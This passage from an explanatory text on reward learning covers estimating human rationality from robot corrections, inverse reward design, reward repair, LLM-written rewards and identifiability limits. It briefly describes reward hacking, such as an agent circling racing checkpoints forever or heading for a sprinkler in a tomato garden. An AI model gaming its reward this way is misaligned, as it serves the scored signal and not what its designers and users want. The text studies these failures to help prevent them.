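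*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) has the robot infer β along with the weights. If she looks careless (low β) under every candidate set of weights, the robot's model probably can't explain what she is doing. For a push, the method compares the force she used with the smallest force that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimated β is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of these two forces. If she pushes with a force of 3 units and the change in height needed 2.8, the difference is 9 − 7.84 = 1.16. If the change needed only 0.5, the difference is 8.75 and the estimate of β is about seven and a half times lower, because most of her effort went into something the robot's features don't capture.

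The robot then scales its usual update by the probability that the push concerned a feature it knows:

change in weights = usual change × P(a known feature explains the push)

In the earlier mug example, a push changed the weight on height by −0.9. If the probability that height explains the push were 0.1, the weight would change by only −0.09.

To test the idea on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee. The robot had a feature for a nearby laptop but none for the person's body. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β and the right weights. β was low for all weights when the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body. But from a different starting position, some routes that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that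 the person cared about the laptop.

In another study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β significantly reduced its regret compared with a fixed β, and people reported less unwanted learning. When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Estimating β therefore seems to do little harm when the robot's features are adequate, but it doesn't teach a robot that lacks the right feature to hold the cup upright. Someone still has to add that feature, perhaps by describing it in words, as in FLEX.

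Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. A low β might mean that the person cares about something the robot doesn't know about, or that she is clumsy, as Ghosal and colleagues would assume. More feedback helps if she is clumsy, but it won't supply a missing feature. The problem also gets harder as the robot's reward function gets more flexible, because a flexible enough neural network can represent some reward that explains almost any single push.

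### How designers really write rewards

Inverse reward design assumes that a written reward works approximately as intended in the training environment, which is plausible if the designer tests her reward there. But according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the assumption fails in that paper's own test environments, where the written reward produces bad behaviour from the start. In the tomato garden, for instance, inverse reward design would treat the agent's trip to the sprinkler as roughly what the designer wanted. Researchers chose these environments because the written rewards fail in them, so the results don't show how often the assumption fails in general. The results do show that the designer can't rely on the assumption in an environment she has only imagined, because she hasn't seen how the agent behaves there.

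*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) found, in computer experiments and a study of experts at work, that designers can overfit a reward to the learning algorithm they test it with. Suppose the garden's owner writes a grass weight of −1 and tests it with a crude learner that never discovers the lawn route. The learner takes the path, and she is satisfied. A robot that assumes perfect planning calculates that her reward leads across the lawn, so it lowers the probability of −3 from 0.50 to 0.12. But the crude learner would have taken the path with either reward, so the probability should have stayed at 0.50. To interpret a written reward, the robot has to simulate the learner the designer used, which may be much worse than its own planner.

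Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge each step by itself, although the agent maximises the total reward. A designer who thinks that being on the path is good might award a point for each step on dirt, and a capable robot would then circle on the path all day. In driving research, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox and colleagues, 2023) applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions and found flaws in nearly all of them. Experts had used and reported these rewards, so the finding supports trusting the behaviour a designer has checked more than the reward numbers she wrote, and it counts against treating her errors as independent and random.

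Reward repair favors lowering rewards over raising them because recorded failures suggest that designers tend to set rewards too high. In many of these failures, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, designers underestimated how small rewards add up, as in a racing game where the agent circles through checkpoints forever, or failed to predict which actions would score best. The paper cites a 2026 analysis by Shang and colleagues that also identifies excessive optimism as the harmful kind of error. But recorded failures are a biased sample, because an agent seeks out whatever its reward function overrates and avoids whatever it underrates, so people seldom see the underestimates.

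If designers tend to be optimistic, the robot's prior should reflect this. If the robot gives lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead of one third each, their average falls from 0 to −5, and even a robot that plans with the average then takes the six-step detour around the lava. This prior uses what researchers know about designers in general and needs no extra information from this particular designer.

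### Rewards drafted by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as code, and whether the choice formula applies to a draft depends on what the designer does with it. If she accepts it unread, no one has compared its behaviour with what she wants, so the formula doesn't apply. The draft may still be good, because the language model was trained on a great deal of text about what people value, but the robot then needs a separate model of how such drafts relate to her true objective.

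If the designer watches the behaviour that several draft rewards produce and picks one, the formula fits better than it does for a reward written by hand. The robot then knows exactly which rewards she chose from, as in active inverse reward design, and doesn't have to guess what else she might have written. Her pick still gives no evidence about a consideration that every draft omits, and drafts from the same model are likely to share omissions.

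Some systems use a program to choose the reward function. *Eureka* (Ma and colleagues, 2023) has a language model write many reward functions, trains an agent on each, and has the model improve those that score best on a separate measure of success. The final reward function is then good evidence about that measure, but it is evidence about the true objective only to the extent that the measure is. The measure can differ from the true objective, just as a written reward function can.

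### Do small errors stay small?

No model of a person will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that when actions are continuous, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's true behaviour in every situation and still lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward.

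Suppose the owner shows the robot where to park by pointing to a spot on a line. If she dislikes wheel marks, she points very close to 41.27 centimetres slightly more often than chance would suggest. The interval is so narrow that this habit hardly affects her overall behaviour, but if she does point there, it is very strong evidence that she dislikes wheel marks. A robot that doesn't know about the habit treats the point like any other and may conclude the opposite. In their proof, Hong and colleagues construct a habit of this kind around exactly the actions that the robot has observed, so they think the situation is unlikely to arise by itself.

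Their good news is a bound on the error:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) · average divergence between the model and the person

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actions the model predicts and those she takes, averaged over the situations she encounters. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.2, and halving the divergence halves this limit. The bound requires that the log-probability of each action curve downwards, by at least c, as the weights change. Roughly, if raising a weight has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. This rules out the habit at 41.27. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that also violates the requirement. In addition, c can be tiny. In the garden at β = 1, if the candidate grass weights extend to −10, c is at most about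 0.0000005. The curve is almost flat there because an owner with such a strong dislike practically never crosses the lawn. The bound is then too loose to be useful.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound alone. In gridworlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. Small errors in the robot's model of the person went with small errors in the reward it inferred. They also trained a program to imitate ten human players, who tended to crash before reaching an off-centre landing pad because they misjudged gravity. The robot's estimate of the pad's location kept improving as its model moved from a near-perfect player towards this imitation. In all these tests the robot had to infer only a single number, and the imitation merged the ten players into one average player, so the problem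 was much simpler than a household with a dozen features and four residents.

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the weights rather than in the robot's behaviour because some environment can always turn a small error in the weights into a large loss. A grass weight of −2.9 instead of −3 makes no difference in most gardens, but it could make a large difference to a robot that mows thousands of lawns if the options in each decision are almost equally good.

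### What perfect data would leave open

The bound also assumes that only one reward fits the data best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* covers the case without that assumption, where the robot has the right model of the person and unlimited data. The robot can then identify the group of rewards that would have produced the same data, but not which reward in the group is the true one. This is harmless if every reward in the group leads to the same result in the robot's intended use.

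One well-known family of indistinguishable rewards comes from adding a term to each step:

new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be zero where a run ends, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Suppose there is a bench halfway along the dirt path and γ is 1. The robot's inferred reward gives 5 points for arriving at the bench and takes them away on leaving. Every complete trip to the gate has the same total as it would without these points, so they don't affect how the robot plans those trips, and neither demonstrations nor comparisons of whole trips can reveal them. But if someone installs a charger at the bench and runs can now end there, the robot would keep the 5 points by stopping at the bench and might prefer it to the gate.

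A data set needs to distinguish only between rewards that would make the robot behave differently in its future tasks. If the worst possible error is an imaginary bonus that always cancels out, the designer can ignore the ambiguity. Otherwise, she needs evidence from more environments.

### Values or irrationality?

A deeper ambiguity remains no matter how many environments are used. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a robot that can already predict everything a person will do. The robot tries to split her behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns her wishes into actions, biases included. They show that any reward fits her behaviour when combined with some planner.

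The garden's owner always takes the path. She may dislike wheel marks and act sensibly, she may love them and always do the opposite of what would satisfy her, or she may have no wishes and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible garden, but if the second is true, a helpful robot should drive on the lawn. Without further assumptions, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

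Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning a sensible account into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The account with no wishes is simpler still, since it only has to describe her behaviour, while a realistic account also has to separate her wishes from her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part as semi-formal because the result depends on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which the true account is very short.

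The usual reply is that modest assumptions are enough. Requiring β to be positive already rules out the owner who works against herself. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration assumes that a person makes the same kinds of mistake when pursuing a reward she was given as when pursuing her own. Armstrong and Mindermann don't dispute that such assumptions can work. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some. But they claim that these assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone, and their argument seems sound.

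Some decisions require stronger assumptions than others. Almost everyone would reject the idea that the owner secretly loves wheel marks. It is much harder to say whether Alice, who asks for avocado toast and eats cake, has a weakness for cake or exaggerates her interest in toast. Reasonable people might disagree, and seeing her eat cake again would not settle it.

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues show that a nearly correct model of the person often gives a nearly correct reward, while Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't tell from behaviour whether the model is nearly correct. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the exact conditions under which each standard model of behaviour can be wrong without spoiling the inferred reward. A designer who knew those conditions would know which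 of her assumptions need the most care.

### When to follow the written reward

If the robot's model of the person is bad enough, the robot would do better to follow the written reward. For example, the robot that assumed a β of 3 for the owner whose β is 0.5 settled on a grass weight of −2.17 after watching her for months, and crossed the lawn when the path grew to five steps. Suppose a designer had written a weight of −3, or even a careless −6, and tested it in a garden with a five-step path. A robot that followed either weight would have stayed on the path, as the owner wanted.

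Following the written reward makes most sense in settings similar to those where someone tested it and was happy with the result. In those settings, a robot that uses inverse reward design usually arrives at the same behaviour, so it gains little from the extra inference and risks using a wrong model. The case for following the written reward is stronger if the other evidence comes from people whose reliability nobody has measured, or from corrections that no known feature explains. Bobu and colleagues' robot does something similar when it leaves its weights almost unchanged after a push it can't explain.

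None of this applies when the robot meets something that was absent from every test, such as lava. The written reward is then no better a guide than the robot's model of the person, and the robot should be cautious or ask. Nor does it apply to a reward that nobody has tested, as in the tomato garden. A robot that declines to learn from a push should still give way to it, since the push may be a correct response to something that neither the designer nor the robot has thought of.
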